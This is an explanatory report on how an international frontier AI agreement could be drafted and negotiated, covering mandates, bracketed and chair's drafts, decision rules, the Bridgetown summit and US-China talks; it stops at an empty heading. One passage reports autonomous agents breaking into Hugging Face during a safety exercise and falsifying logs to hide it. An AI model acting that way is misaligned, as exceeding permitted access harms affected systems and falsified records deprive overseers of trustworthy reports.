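# Drafting and Negotiating an International Agreement on Frontier AI

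## What is being negotiated on frontier AI, and how treaty texts come about

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. A few companies, most of them American or Chinese, train these models in very large data centres and release them worldwide. In an international agreement on frontier AI, states would accept common rules for training and releasing these models. As of December 2026, governments are not negotiating a binding treaty of this kind. So far they have held summits and dialogues and issued voluntary calls. The United States and China have also arranged to warn each other of AI incidents, but they have not yet said publicly what counts as an incident.

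### Rules on training and rules on deployment

Rules on training govern what a developer may build. A treaty could cap the computing power used in one training run, require notice to a government before a run above a certain size begins, or forbid such runs in data centres without adequate security. Rules on deployment cover which tests the developer runs before releasing the finished model, whether outsiders check those tests, who gets access to the model, and what the developer must report after something goes wrong.

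A drafter has to treat training and deployment separately because they burden different states. A cap on training constrains the few countries that host developers and large data centres, while the other parties mainly verify compliance. Deployment rules affect every country where people use the model. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said in November that a few places may develop the models but the risks can spread anywhere, according to HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. Gill also noted that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six. Many states would therefore be unable, for now, to comply with a rule that required every state to test models and handle incidents.

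Compliance checks also differ. A state with the right staff can test a released model itself, but it needs evidence from inside a rival's data centres to verify a cap on training.

Nearly all government proposals concern deployment rather than training. Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, who leads the American side of the AI talks with China, said on 10 November that the two countries expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Gilad Abiri's opinion piece in Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), likewise proposes that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. The closest thing to a demand for training rules has come from industry. In September the heads of the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI, along with Elon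 Musk, asked for slower AI development and stricter safety measures, according to Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta wanted development to continue at a fast pace.

It can be unclear whether an incident involves a deployed model. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, describes a case in which nearly 700 autonomous agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise, then falsified logs to try to hide it. If a treaty covered only "deployed" models, the company or its government could argue that a safety exercise is not deployment, so the break-in did not have to be reported.

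### How a treaty text comes about

A treaty starts with a mandate, a decision by states to open negotiations and set their subject, participants, deadline and rules. The mandate for the Minamata Convention, the UN convention on mercury, came in February 2009, when the governing council of the UN Environment Programme decided that governments should negotiate a binding text and finish by 2013. A mandate also settles who will chair the talks, or how delegations will choose that person. In the UN General Assembly, the job often goes to two ambassadors, called co-facilitators.

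Drafting often begins with the chair or the secretariat circulating an elements paper, which lists points the treaty might contain but has no treaty language. The zero draft comes next. It is the first full draft and is open for comment. Once delegations accept a draft as the basis for their talks, it becomes the negotiating text. Accepting it does not commit them to its contents, so a delegation can agree to work from a draft even if it dislikes every article.

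Delegations then hold readings, in which they go through the draft paragraph by paragraph and propose changes. They may put square brackets around every word or alternative not yet agreed, which produces a bracketed draft. A draft that the secretariat updates after each session is called a rolling text. Alternatively, the chair writes one clean draft, known as a chair's single text, and revises it after hearing criticism. Near the end, delegations tend to settle the hardest clauses as a package, accepting or rejecting several together so that a gain on one can offset a loss on another. The mercury talks took five sessions, from June 2010 to January 2013.

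Adoption fixes the wording of a treaty. States can adopt a text by vote or by consensus, which means only that no delegation formally objects. Consensus is easier to reach than unanimity because a government that dislikes the text can stay silent. Under a silence procedure, delegations don't need to meet, and the text counts as accepted unless one of them objects in writing before a deadline.

A treaty does not bind any state when it is adopted. States sign it next, which usually signals intent without creating the treaty's main duties, although the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties obliges a signatory to avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose while it decides whether to ratify. Ratification is the state's formal consent to be bound, normally after some domestic approval. In the United States, a treaty in the constitutional sense needs the approval of two-thirds of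 the senators present. The treaty enters into force when it meets the condition set in its text, typically a number of ratifications, and from then on it binds the states that ratified it. Governments adopted the mercury treaty in October 2013, and it entered into force in August 2017, after fifty ratifications. The process took eight and a half years from mandate to binding law, and mercury itself did not change in that time. An AI treaty that moved at this pace would take effect many model generations after its drafters had settled the definitions.

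### What binds and what does not

Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty is a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whatever its title. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, open for signature since 2024, is a treaty under this definition, though it covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law across AI generally rather than frontier models in particular.

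UN General Assembly resolutions mostly make recommendations, but they can also direct the UN's own bodies, which has mattered more for AI. A 2025 resolution set up a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with consultations among governments due in 2027. The panel has 40 experts, according to *Secretary-General's remarks at the AI Impact Summit Opening Ceremony*. The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, a few weeks after the panel warned that AI could cause catastrophic harm, according to UNRIC's *From AI to 'killer robots'*. Even senior officials often use words like "agreement" loosely. In *Secretary-General's remarks at High-level Multi-Stakeholder Informal Meeting to Launch the Global Dialogue*, Guterres called the 2024 Global Digital Compact "the first universal agreement on AI governance". All UN members adopted the Compact, but it is an annex to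 a resolution and is not legally binding.

A declaration is a political statement by governments at a meeting. They may fight over its wording as hard as over a treaty's, and the penalty for breaking it is embarrassment. In a voluntary call, one or two governments write the text and invite others to sign. Norway and Finland have issued such a call for the control of frontier models, and France's Paris Call takes signatures from AI companies as well as states. Because signatories can join without negotiating, calls gather names quickly, but a treaty negotiator can learn little from a long list of names about what those governments would accept as an obligation.

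### One clause in two forms

Suppose delegations want a duty to report serious incidents. The clause below is invented. After a first reading, a bracketed draft of it might run:

> Each Party [shall] [should] notify [all other Parties] [the Secretariat] of any serious incident involving a frontier AI model [developed or] deployed in its territory [within seventy-two hours] [without undue delay] [, unless notification would harm its national security].

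No one objects to the words outside the brackets for now. The brackets contain five open choices with two options each, so the sentence could become any of 32 clauses. Some of the choices matter more than they appear to. "Shall" creates a duty, while "should" only makes a recommendation. The words "developed or" determine whether the clause covers a model still in testing, which is the Hugging Face problem again. The exception at the end could nullify the rest of the clause, because each Party would judge its own national security.

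A chair who had sat through the same debate might instead hand out this:

> Each Party shall notify the Secretariat without undue delay, and within seven days at the latest, of any serious incident involving a frontier AI model developed or deployed in its territory. A Party may withhold details whose disclosure would harm its national security, but not the fact that the incident occurred.

No delegation has agreed to that version, and none had proposed seven days. The chair is guessing at a compromise they might accept. States that wanted a firm duty get the word "shall" and coverage of models still in development, while states that feared exposure get more time and may withhold the details. Delegations then tell the chair what they cannot accept, and the chair revises the text. The bracketed draft shows exactly where delegations disagree, but not how they might resolve it. The clean draft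 proposes a resolution, though a newcomer could easily mistake it for a settled text. The main practical question for anyone designing such talks is whether negotiators reach agreement more often from brackets or from a chair's clean text.

### The Bridgetown summit

On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and Barbadian Prime Minister Mia Mottley hosted the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety. The organisers expected ministers from Norway and Finland, AI company leaders, heads of national AI safety institutes, a senior American diplomat and some Chinese experts. They kept military uses off the agenda and, according to HeadTopics, planned no negotiated outcome, so delegations had no draft to work on.

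In his address to the summit, Guterres asked states to "develop within the next year" a multilateral framework for AI risk management with independent oversight; Arab News quotes the sentence in full. Speaking to reporters at the close, he asked states to "begin discussions" on such a framework, as FinanzNachrichten's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports. Only the first request sets a deadline for finishing the framework, so a government in no hurry could endorse the second without giving anything up.

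Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder* lists what the framework would include: shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, clear safeguards and standards, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, and help for countries to put these into practice. The list resembles an elements paper, except that no body of states had asked for one. Gill said beforehand that the framework was neither a treaty nor a regulation and would give countries a structure for building their own safety arrangements. WAM (2026) reports that Guterres also said he was not proposing a one-size-fits-all model, and spoke instead of comparable assessments, common terminology and shared lessons from serious incidents. Independent oversight is the hard item on the list because it requires a government to give outsiders access to its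 leading companies' models, whereas it can adopt common test methods at home without giving anything up.

The guests and the co-host proposed bolder ideas. Mottley wanted AI laboratories to pay if one of their agents hacked a bank in Barbados, and wanted each sale of a model to be conditional on the buyer's government having the power to switch it off. French President Emmanuel Macron argued by video that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call before they get access to markets. All three proposals would need binding national or international rules, and the framework, as UN officials describe it, contains none.

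Interest is broad. Gill counted 135 leaders who raised AI concerns during this year's high-level week of the General Assembly, up from three in 2017, and Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the July Dialogue had never before joined an AI discussion. But the summit did not supply a mandate for talks, which a Secretary-General can propose but only states can open. Berliner Zeitung describes the hosts' closing statement as a political appeal without firm funding, and notes that the proposed fund for poorer countries, with a first target of about three billion dollars, has no named donors. It also found no evidence of a commitment from Washington or Beijing. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will inherit the one-year deadline. According to Mediafax, he will recommend the subject to the next Secretary-General.

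### The US–China dialogue and the incident channel

The United States and China, the two countries that matter most for a frontier AI treaty, have been holding separate talks with each other. At a summit in Washington in late September 2026, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a regular dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. In its fact sheet, summarised in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the White House promised the next meeting by November.

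Each government published its own account. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that the two were close, but the White House wrote "SI", for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and stated that the leaders had agreed to use it. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* quotes the Chinese foreign ministry's reply that China "respects the US side's wording", but the ministry kept "AI" in its own account. Treaty drafters would have to agree on one term in the first article.

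Reports also differ on whether the dialogue had already begun. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, wrote on 24 September that the two countries had just held their first dialogue, and UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* names Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng as its chairs. But Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* calls the November talks inaugural. Most likely, the trade negotiators held a first exchange just before the summit and the presidents then turned it into a series. The White House's phrase "next meeting" fits that explanation.

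The incident channel is still largely undefined. Berkowitz noted that nobody had explained which incidents would justify its use or what each side would tell the other. Paul Triolo, a technology-policy consultant, told VOA that both governments first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents to them. He said they must then agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and that both need technical staff to run the channel. Triolo thought a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent that gains unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expected the two sides to concentrate on incidents that do grave damage to people or the economy, such as an AI system accidentally launching a cyberattack that forces a hospital to close. The Hugging Face break-in arguably meets Triolo's threshold,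 at least if the computers were in the other country, but not Chan's.

Chinese commentators ask for much the same, with more emphasis on enforcement. Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* reprints a post from Yuyuan Tantian, an account close to the Chinese state broadcaster, which reports that time was very short in September and that specific questions would wait for November. The post says the November round should define "major risk" and then settle which incidents each side must report, how fast, with what information, and what should follow if a side fails to report. These questions match most of the blanks in the bracketed clause above.

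Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the US Commerce Department issued new limits on remote access to advanced chips. Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to stay under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Chinese account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough. The next day Trump told reporters that the two would create "joint guardrails"; WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) adds that neither the content nor the timetable was public. Bessent then told CNBC that the presidents had agreed humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. That would be a substantial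 commitment, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that it appears in no written statement from the talks, so neither government has any wording to which it could hold the other.

The scheduled dialogue round was separate from the presidents' meeting. UDN, the only outlet known to have given a date, reported that the two sides had set the round for 27 November. On 24 November, Caixin still described it as due that month. As of early December, no published account confirms that the delegations met or describes what they produced, so the September terms are the latest in writing. Trump and Xi will probably meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

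Chan told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's modest results may already be close to the most the two countries can agree on, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up. Melanie Sisson of Brookings is a little more hopeful and thinks even a small agreement could be something to build on. The two governments' actions in November fit McGuire's view better. They also disagree about where wider rules should come from. Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation", while the Chinese foreign ministry wants the UN at the centre.

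The table also includes two tracks that are not specifically about frontier AI: the Council of Europe convention and the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, which governments recently extended to 2028.

| Track | Participants | Legal force | Negotiated text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guterres's proposed risk management framework | Open to all UN members; no known US or Chinese commitment | None; UN officials say it is not a treaty | No |
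| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | UN members, with experts and companies | None; a forum for discussion | No; consultations due in 2027 |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | United States and China | Political commitment | No joint text in public; two separate accounts |
| Norwegian–Finnish call | 32 states and the European Commission | Voluntary | A call to sign, no treaty text |
| Paris Call | 18 national leaders and 11 AI leaders, by Macron's count | Voluntary | A call to sign, no treaty text |
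| Geneva talks on autonomous weapons | Parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | Undecided | Draft still under negotiation |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | Council of Europe members and other states that join | Binding on states that ratify, once in force | Yes, complete since 2024 |

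## Choosing the forum, the mandate and the decision rule

A short mandate can settle much of a treaty before negotiations begin. In December 2016 the UN General Assembly opened talks on a nuclear weapons ban by calling for "a legally binding instrument to prohibit nuclear weapons, leading towards their total elimination", according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Draft Treaty to Prohibit Nuclear Weapons adopted by 122 Countries* (2017). This wording fixed the subject, the legal form and most of the result, so a government that meant to keep its warheads knew before the first session that it would be arguing against the mandate itself.

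Governments agree on much less about frontier AI, so they would have to put more in writing. The UN cybercrime convention is a better model. The General Assembly voted in December 2019 to start work on that treaty. Its three-page resolution *Countering the use of information and communications technologies for criminal purposes* (2021) settled the working terms in May 2021.

### What a mandate has to settle

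The hardest part of defining the subject of a frontier AI agreement is deciding what to leave out, and excluding military use is the choice most likely to determine which states take part. Armed forces will not open their systems to foreign inspectors, and a proposed 2027 mandate on autonomous weapons would cover part of the subject separately. The Council of Europe's AI convention excludes national defence altogether. But the United States and China care a great deal about military use. The incident channel that Washington proposed in September was meant for incidents with national security implications, according to Cyprus Mail's *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars* (2026).

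The wording of a military exclusion matters more than its presence. If a mandate excludes "AI for military purposes", a developer that also sells its model to a defence ministry could argue that the whole model, including its training, falls outside the treaty. If the mandate excludes only "the use of AI in military operations", the developer still has to test the model and report incidents, and only the model's use in those operations is exempt. A drafter who wants any rules on training needs the narrower version, because every frontier model could be useful to an army.

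States can commit to a binding treaty at the start, as they did on nuclear weapons, or decide the agreement's legal form later. Governments opened the talks that led to the Paris climate agreement with a mandate for "a protocol, another legal instrument or an agreed outcome with legal force", which let them begin without agreeing on which of these they were writing. A similarly vague mandate might persuade the United States to join talks on AI, but it would also let a delegation spend two years arguing that the talks were never meant to produce a treaty.

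The cybercrime committee was "open-ended", which in UN usage means that every member state could take part. The rules for observers were more contentious. Non-governmental organisations with standing UN accreditation could register. For everyone else, including companies and universities, the chair drew up a list, states could object to names on it, and the committee made the final decision. Britain proposed the amendment that gave the committee this decision, complaining that the draft let any single state veto an outside group. The General Assembly adopted the amendment by 82 votes to 33, with 43 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Resolution Outlining Terms for Negotiating Cybercrime Treaty*. In AI talks, such a list would include the companies that know how the models work.

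The committee elected an Algerian diplomat, Faouzia Boumaiza Mebarki, as chair, along with a rapporteur and thirteen vice-chairs, among them an American, a Russian and a Chinese official. These officers make up the Bureau, which steers the committee's work. In this committee, the Bureau also decided when a vote could take place.

The resolution provided for at least six sessions of ten days, split between New York and Vienna. Caribbean states had pushed for more time in New York, because many small countries have no mission in Vienna. Sixty days were too few, and delegations were still divided at what should have been their last session, in February 2024. GI-TOC's *cyber convention check in reconvened session* (2024), from a research network on organised crime, describes the extra session that opened that July to close the gaps. If states took up an AI framework at once, Guterres's deadline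 would leave them roughly a year, enough for three or four sessions on the original schedule.

### Consensus, majority and the fallback vote

A mandate also has to specify what happens when a state objects. Under pure consensus, one formal objection blocks adoption of the text. Under majority voting, the threshold is usually either a simple majority or two-thirds of those "present and voting", a phrase that excludes abstentions from the count. If a treaty conference sets no rule, the default under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties is two-thirds. The third option is consensus with a fallback vote, in which delegations must first try for consensus and may vote only if that fails.

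The cybercrime committee used the third decision rule. It could decide matters of substance by a two-thirds majority, but only after the chair, acting on a decision of the Bureau, had told delegations that "every effort to reach agreement by consensus has been exhausted". This meant that a single delegation could not block the treaty or force an early vote.

States fought hard over this rule for the cybercrime treaty. Russia had sponsored the project, and its draft relied on the General Assembly's ordinary rules, which for a committee normally means a simple majority. Its delegate explained that "no single delegation will be able to block the consensus". Brazil proposed the two-thirds threshold instead. China, Cuba and Syria opposed the change, while the European Union, which would have preferred full consensus, backed it as the next best option. The vote that opened the talks helps explain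 these positions. CircleID's *U.N. Approves Resolution to Combat Cybercrime Despite Opposition* (2019) reports that it passed by 79 to 60 with 33 abstentions, or 57% of the votes cast. With the same line-up, Russia's side could have written the treaty alone under a simple majority but not under Brazil's rule. Brazil's proposal passed by 88 to 42, with 32 abstentions. It received 68% of the votes cast, just above the two-thirds threshold it set.

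### How much does the number of states matter?

A simple model shows why negotiators worry about large groups of states. Under pure consensus, a text passes only if no state blocks it. If each of *n* states independently has the same chance *p* of blocking, the text passes with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1%, that is 0.99^193, or about 14%, for the full UN membership, and 0.99^20, or about 82%, for a group of twenty.

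| Chance that each state blocks | 20 states | 193 states |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | 82% |
| 1% | 82% | 14% |
| 5% | 36% | 0.005% |

Under a two-thirds rule with all 193 states voting, 65 would have to vote no to block adoption. In this model, with *p* at 1%, that essentially never happens.

The model shows how quickly small risks add up, but it is unsuitable for forecasting a negotiation because states don't decide independently. At the last cybercrime session, Egypt spoke on behalf of itself, thirty other states and the State of Palestine, and Canada had earlier submitted a proposal on behalf of a group of 66 states and the EU. If the 193 members behaved like thirty blocs, each with a 1% chance of blocking, the text would pass 74% of the time. A government with a mild objection is also less likely to voice it if it would stand alone.

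Other effects push the opposite way. A state that would have accepted the text may threaten to block it to extract a concession. The chance of blocking also depends on the text. Under pure consensus, a chair can lower that chance for every state by deleting whatever any of them dislikes, which produces a weak treaty rather than a failed one. I expect this outcome to be more common, but the formula cannot capture it.

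A calculation that gives every state the same chance of blocking the text leaves out what a small group loses. Suppose there are twenty states, including the United States and China, and that those two each have a 30% chance of blocking while the other eighteen each have a 1% chance. The text then has a 41% chance of passing. Without the United States and China, the chance rises to 83%, but the eighteen would be making rules for models that other countries build. A small group also excludes most of the governments that would have to handle incidents at home, and those governments have little reason to adopt rules they didn't help write.

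### The rules in practice

Delegations voted on parts of the cybercrime convention in August 2024, although it is usually described as adopted by consensus. According to the committee's own record, the UN General Assembly's *Draft report* (2024), the chair proposed approving the text by consensus and Iran objected to several of its provisions. The chair then announced that the Bureau considered consensus efforts exhausted, and delegations voted on the provisions Iran had objected to. *The final call* (Walker and Oliveira, 2024) lists these as a human rights clause, parts of two articles on sexual images, the safeguards on police powers, and the grounds for refusing to cooperate with another state.

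Iran lost every vote over the text of the UN cybercrime treaty. Its attempt to delete the human rights clause failed by 102 to 23, with 26 abstentions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UN Adopts Controversial Cybercrime Treaty* (2024). The chair then asked again for consensus on the whole text, and nobody objected, including the governments that had voted with Iran. Under pure consensus, Iran could have blocked the treaty until the clause was removed. The fallback to voting let Iran record its objections and lose, which may be why it did not object to the final text.

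Russia, which had started the process, did not get the treaty it wanted either. It had asked for one covering "extremism" and "discrediting the authorities", received one on hacking and fraud, and plans to ratify it with reservations, according to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’* (2026). A sponsor of an AI mandate should likewise expect the final treaty to differ from its proposal. Support has been broad so far, with 95 signatures by October 2026 according to a Russian official quoted in Sputnik Việt Nam's *95 quốc gia đã ký Công ước LHQ về tội phạm mạng* (2026), but Walker and Oliveira had asked whether the countries that hold the data and the technology would join quickly enough for the treaty to work.

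Negotiators finished the treaty banning nuclear weapons in four weeks of talks, and 122 states voted for it on 7 July 2017, as the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty Adopted* reports. The conference president first asked whether there was consensus and got a standing ovation, according to the International Peace Bureau's *Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty adopted* (2017). The Netherlands then requested a vote and cast the only vote against, while Singapore abstained.

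Nearly every state at the talks agreed to the treaty banning nuclear weapons, but the nine nuclear-armed states, Japan and most of NATO did not take part, according to *122 countries adopt global treaty banning nuclear weapons*. Supporters never claimed that the treaty would bind those states. They hoped to strengthen the norm against nuclear weapons and put pressure on the nuclear-armed states over time, so voting without them was reasonable. A cap on AI training runs, by contrast, has to change what a few developers do within months, and a norm that their governments reject would do little to achieve that.

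The UN's cybersecurity talks, which are separate from the cybercrime treaty, split into two tracks after a small consensus group failed to agree. From 2004 a Group of Governmental Experts from a limited number of countries discussed how states should behave in cyberspace. Its 2015 report set out eleven voluntary norms, such as not attacking another country's critical infrastructure. The next group deadlocked in 2017 over self-defence and the laws of war. In 2018 the General Assembly created a Russian-sponsored working group open to all members and a new American-backed expert group, according to *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, an opinion column in The Indian Express by a defence and technology adviser.

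The group deadlocked because its members disagreed about when a state may use force, not because it was too large. With about 25 members, it would have had a 78% chance of success in the 1% model. Without a fallback vote, the losing side's best move was to seek another forum. The damage was limited. Both tracks reaffirmed the eleven norms in 2021, and a permanent UN body has since replaced the open group. But the norms are still voluntary after more than two decades of talks.

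### Where frontier AI talks could take place

Every country affected by deployed models has a seat in the General Assembly, where a majority can open negotiations over the objections of powerful states. The Assembly also has a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI. The Dialogue next meets in New York in 2027, according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General Welcomes General Assembly Decision to Establish New Mechanisms*. The obvious sponsors for a mandate are the signatories of the Norwegian–Finnish call. Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) reports that they have already asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

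American opposition is the main drawback of using the UN General Assembly. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the members of the UN's scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, according to the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting no, and America's European and Asian allies voted yes. The American delegate called the panel a serious overreach of the UN's mandate. If a body that only writes reports gets this reaction, sponsors could probably win a vote to start treaty talks and still not get the United States to take part.

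**A stand-alone conference.** States that want a treaty can convene their own conference, under UN auspices or outside them, and choose rules that suit them. This can be faster, but powerful states may boycott it, as the nuclear powers boycotted the talks on the nuclear ban treaty. A boycott would do less harm to rules on deployment than it did to the nuclear ban, because AI companies want customers everywhere, whereas nuclear powers don't sell warheads to the countries that banned them. If sixty countries agreed to require independent testing before a model goes on sale, an American developer would have to comply in those markets even if Washington opposed the treaty. Rules on training would be as vulnerable to a boycott as the nuclear ban was.

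Negotiators could use a regional body open to outsiders, such as the Council of Europe, which already has an AI convention that non-European states can join. Its 2001 Budapest Convention on cybercrime supplied wording for the UN cybercrime treaty, including the provisions that compel service providers to hand over data. The Council of Europe welcomed the UN deal as an important achievement in *United Nations treaty on cybercrime agreed by the Ad Hoc Committee* (2024). Like-minded governments can draft faster and keep stronger safeguards, but other states may not accept the result. Russia never joined the Budapest Convention and went to the UN for a rival treaty, and China could respond the same way to an AI text written in Strasbourg. Walker and Oliveira also warn that the borrowed clauses may work differently in a global treaty, whose parties want different things from it.

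At the AI summits, each government decides whether to sign the joint statement, so none can block the others. In Paris in 2025, 61 countries signed, including China, but the United States and Britain refused (Sài Gòn Giải Phóng, *61 quốc gia ký tuyên bố chung về AI*). In Delhi a year later, 86 signed, including the United States, even though the head of the American delegation had said the day before the statement's release, "We totally reject global governance of AI". The hosts delayed the statement by a day to collect more names, and it contained only voluntary measures, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026). Summits are good for spreading a shared vocabulary, but AI100, a Stanford research project, concluded in November that their declarations have neither legal force nor normative effect, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant.

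The United States and China, the two governments that matter most for rules on AI training, could settle the difficult technical terms of a core text without negotiating with 191 other states, then open it to them later. The 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere is a good precedent. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated it in under two weeks and opened it to all states, and most joined, though France and China did not. The drawback for the other states is that they could only accept or reject the finished text, which would probably contain little about access to models or help with incidents.

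There is no core text to open yet. The US-China dialogue is part of the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, so a dispute over chips or tariffs could easily stall it. Its agenda so far covers only testing methods and the incident channel.

The two countries are therefore most likely to write an incident clause first, and it would be easy to extend to other countries. A General Assembly committee that can decide by a two-thirds vote if consensus fails could start on rules for testing and release now, without waiting for that clause. An American boycott would damage its work less than it would damage talks on training. Both efforts should use the same definition of an incident from the beginning. The rival cybersecurity tracks stayed compatible largely because both started from the same eleven norms, and frontier AI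 has no such list yet.

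## Writing the first draft

Once states have a mandate, a person or government writes the first draft. The drafter chooses the defined terms, the order of the articles and the opening figure for each limit. Any other delegation that wants to change these has to use up time and goodwill to do so.

### Who holds the pen

In UN talks, the chair is usually responsible for the first draft, and the secretariat does much of the writing. The chair officially has no national position to defend, so delegations will consider the draft before objecting to it. The secretariat contributes standard clauses and knowledge of how older treaties solved the same problem. It is weaker on the technical side of frontier AI, because few treaty lawyers can tell whether an inspector could measure what a clause limits.

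A single state can also write the first draft, which helps it far more when most of the other states already share its aim. Austria drafted the early texts of the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, and much of its design survived. The states at those talks already wanted a ban. Russia submitted a full draft of the cybercrime convention in 2021 but did not get the treaty it wanted. A large minority of the states at those talks had voted against holding them at all. If the United States or China drafted an AI agreement, its draft would be the best informed, but other states would trust it least.

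Several like-minded states can write together as a "group of friends", which gives their text supporters from the start. But the group can also look like a bloc. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that in November the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains. Asked about it, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson objected to closed, exclusive groupings. A group that wants China to work from its text should recruit a government Beijing trusts before circulating it.

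Outside experts can propose terms that no foreign ministry would dare to, because they don't have to defend a draft at home. They have written the fullest treaty language on frontier AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that expects superhuman AI to be catastrophic if built soon, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which has numbered articles, notes and precedents for most of the articles. An annotated version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that states spread their nuclear rules over several treaties. For comparison, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) is a draft moratorium that borrows from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties, while *International Agreements on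 AI Safety* (2025) would allow large training runs under audit.

In September 2026, Brookings published *Advancing human control of military AI*, with recommendations by an American and a Chinese scholar, Melanie Sisson and Tianjiao Jiang. It presents two national perspectives side by side but contains no treaty clause that both scholars endorse. *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal*, a post in the Sinocism newsletter that Bill co-wrote with an AI model called Astra, sets out a structure for US–China talks. It would let AI companies advise governments but not negotiate commitments for them, which is a sensible rule for drafting too.

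The MIRI draft illustrates what the first writer gains. Its third article sets up an Executive Council whose initial members are the United States and China, each with a veto. MIRI explains in its notes that it did not want to prejudge who else would sit there. But if delegations adopted this as their negotiating text, India or France would have to ask for a seat and persuade the two countries already named to dilute their power.

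### From submissions to a zero draft

A chair normally begins by putting questions to governments and admitted observers, who answer in writing. The secretariat sorts the answers by subject. The chair then condenses them into an elements paper and, after comments, writes the zero draft. The UN used both an elements paper and a zero draft in 2025 for the resolution on its AI panel and Dialogue.

One government might want a report within a day of any break-in by an AI agent, another might want to hear only about incidents with victims abroad, and a third might want its armed forces left out. An elements paper can satisfy all three with the line "notification of serious incidents: scope, time limit, recipient, exceptions". The zero draft has to specify the time limit and the exceptions, so for the first time at least one government will not get what it wants. The chair should therefore use the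 earlier stage to find out which concessions each government could accept. One way is to ask every government for its preferred wording, with an example of an event the wording would cover and an example of one it would not. The examples help because delegations that propose the same words often have different events in mind.

The drafter also chooses the verbs. In 2026 Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", in which the companies "believe" that each of them "should" adopt four layers of controls and audits. They used "will" only for a promise to meet regularly. *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, written for Homeland Security News Wire by someone who used to negotiate national security agreements with companies for the US government, recommends removing "believe" and "should" because nobody can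 ever show that a signatory broke a commitment worded that way.

### What to call the technology

The White House says Trump and Xi agreed in September on "super intelligence", but Beijing has kept writing "AI". War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) quotes the American account, which announces a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and the Chinese one, which says the two countries "can continue their dialogue on AI". VOA reports that the Chinese spokesperson said in November that "SI" should benefit all humanity. This is weak evidence that Beijing changed its vocabulary, because VOA is a US government broadcaster, paraphrased the remark, and switches between "SI" and "AI" in the same story.

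Trump told reporters that he and Xi had spent little time on AI and that most of it went on the name, according to *Mỹ - Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng* in the Hanoi newspaper An ninh Thủ đô. In a treaty, the name would affect what the duties cover. Washington uses "SI", for "super intelligence", to mean AI, including the models on sale today. In the MIRI draft, "artificial superintelligence" means a future system able to destroy humanity. A promise not to develop "super intelligence" would therefore ban the whole industry under Washington's usage, but no existing product under the MIRI definition. Translation is also a problem, because the usual Chinese term for AI is 人工智能, while 超级智能, the literal rendering of "super intelligence", suggests something well beyond it. Under the Vienna Convention, each authentic language version of a treaty normally has equal authority, so a Chinese developer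 could argue that rules on 超级智能 don't apply to its current models.

The easiest solution is to define a term with no history, such as "covered model", once and use it in every operative clause. The title and preamble can then use whatever name the presidents want. Since Trump plainly cares about the name, China might get something in return for accepting the one he prefers.

### Which systems the treaty covers

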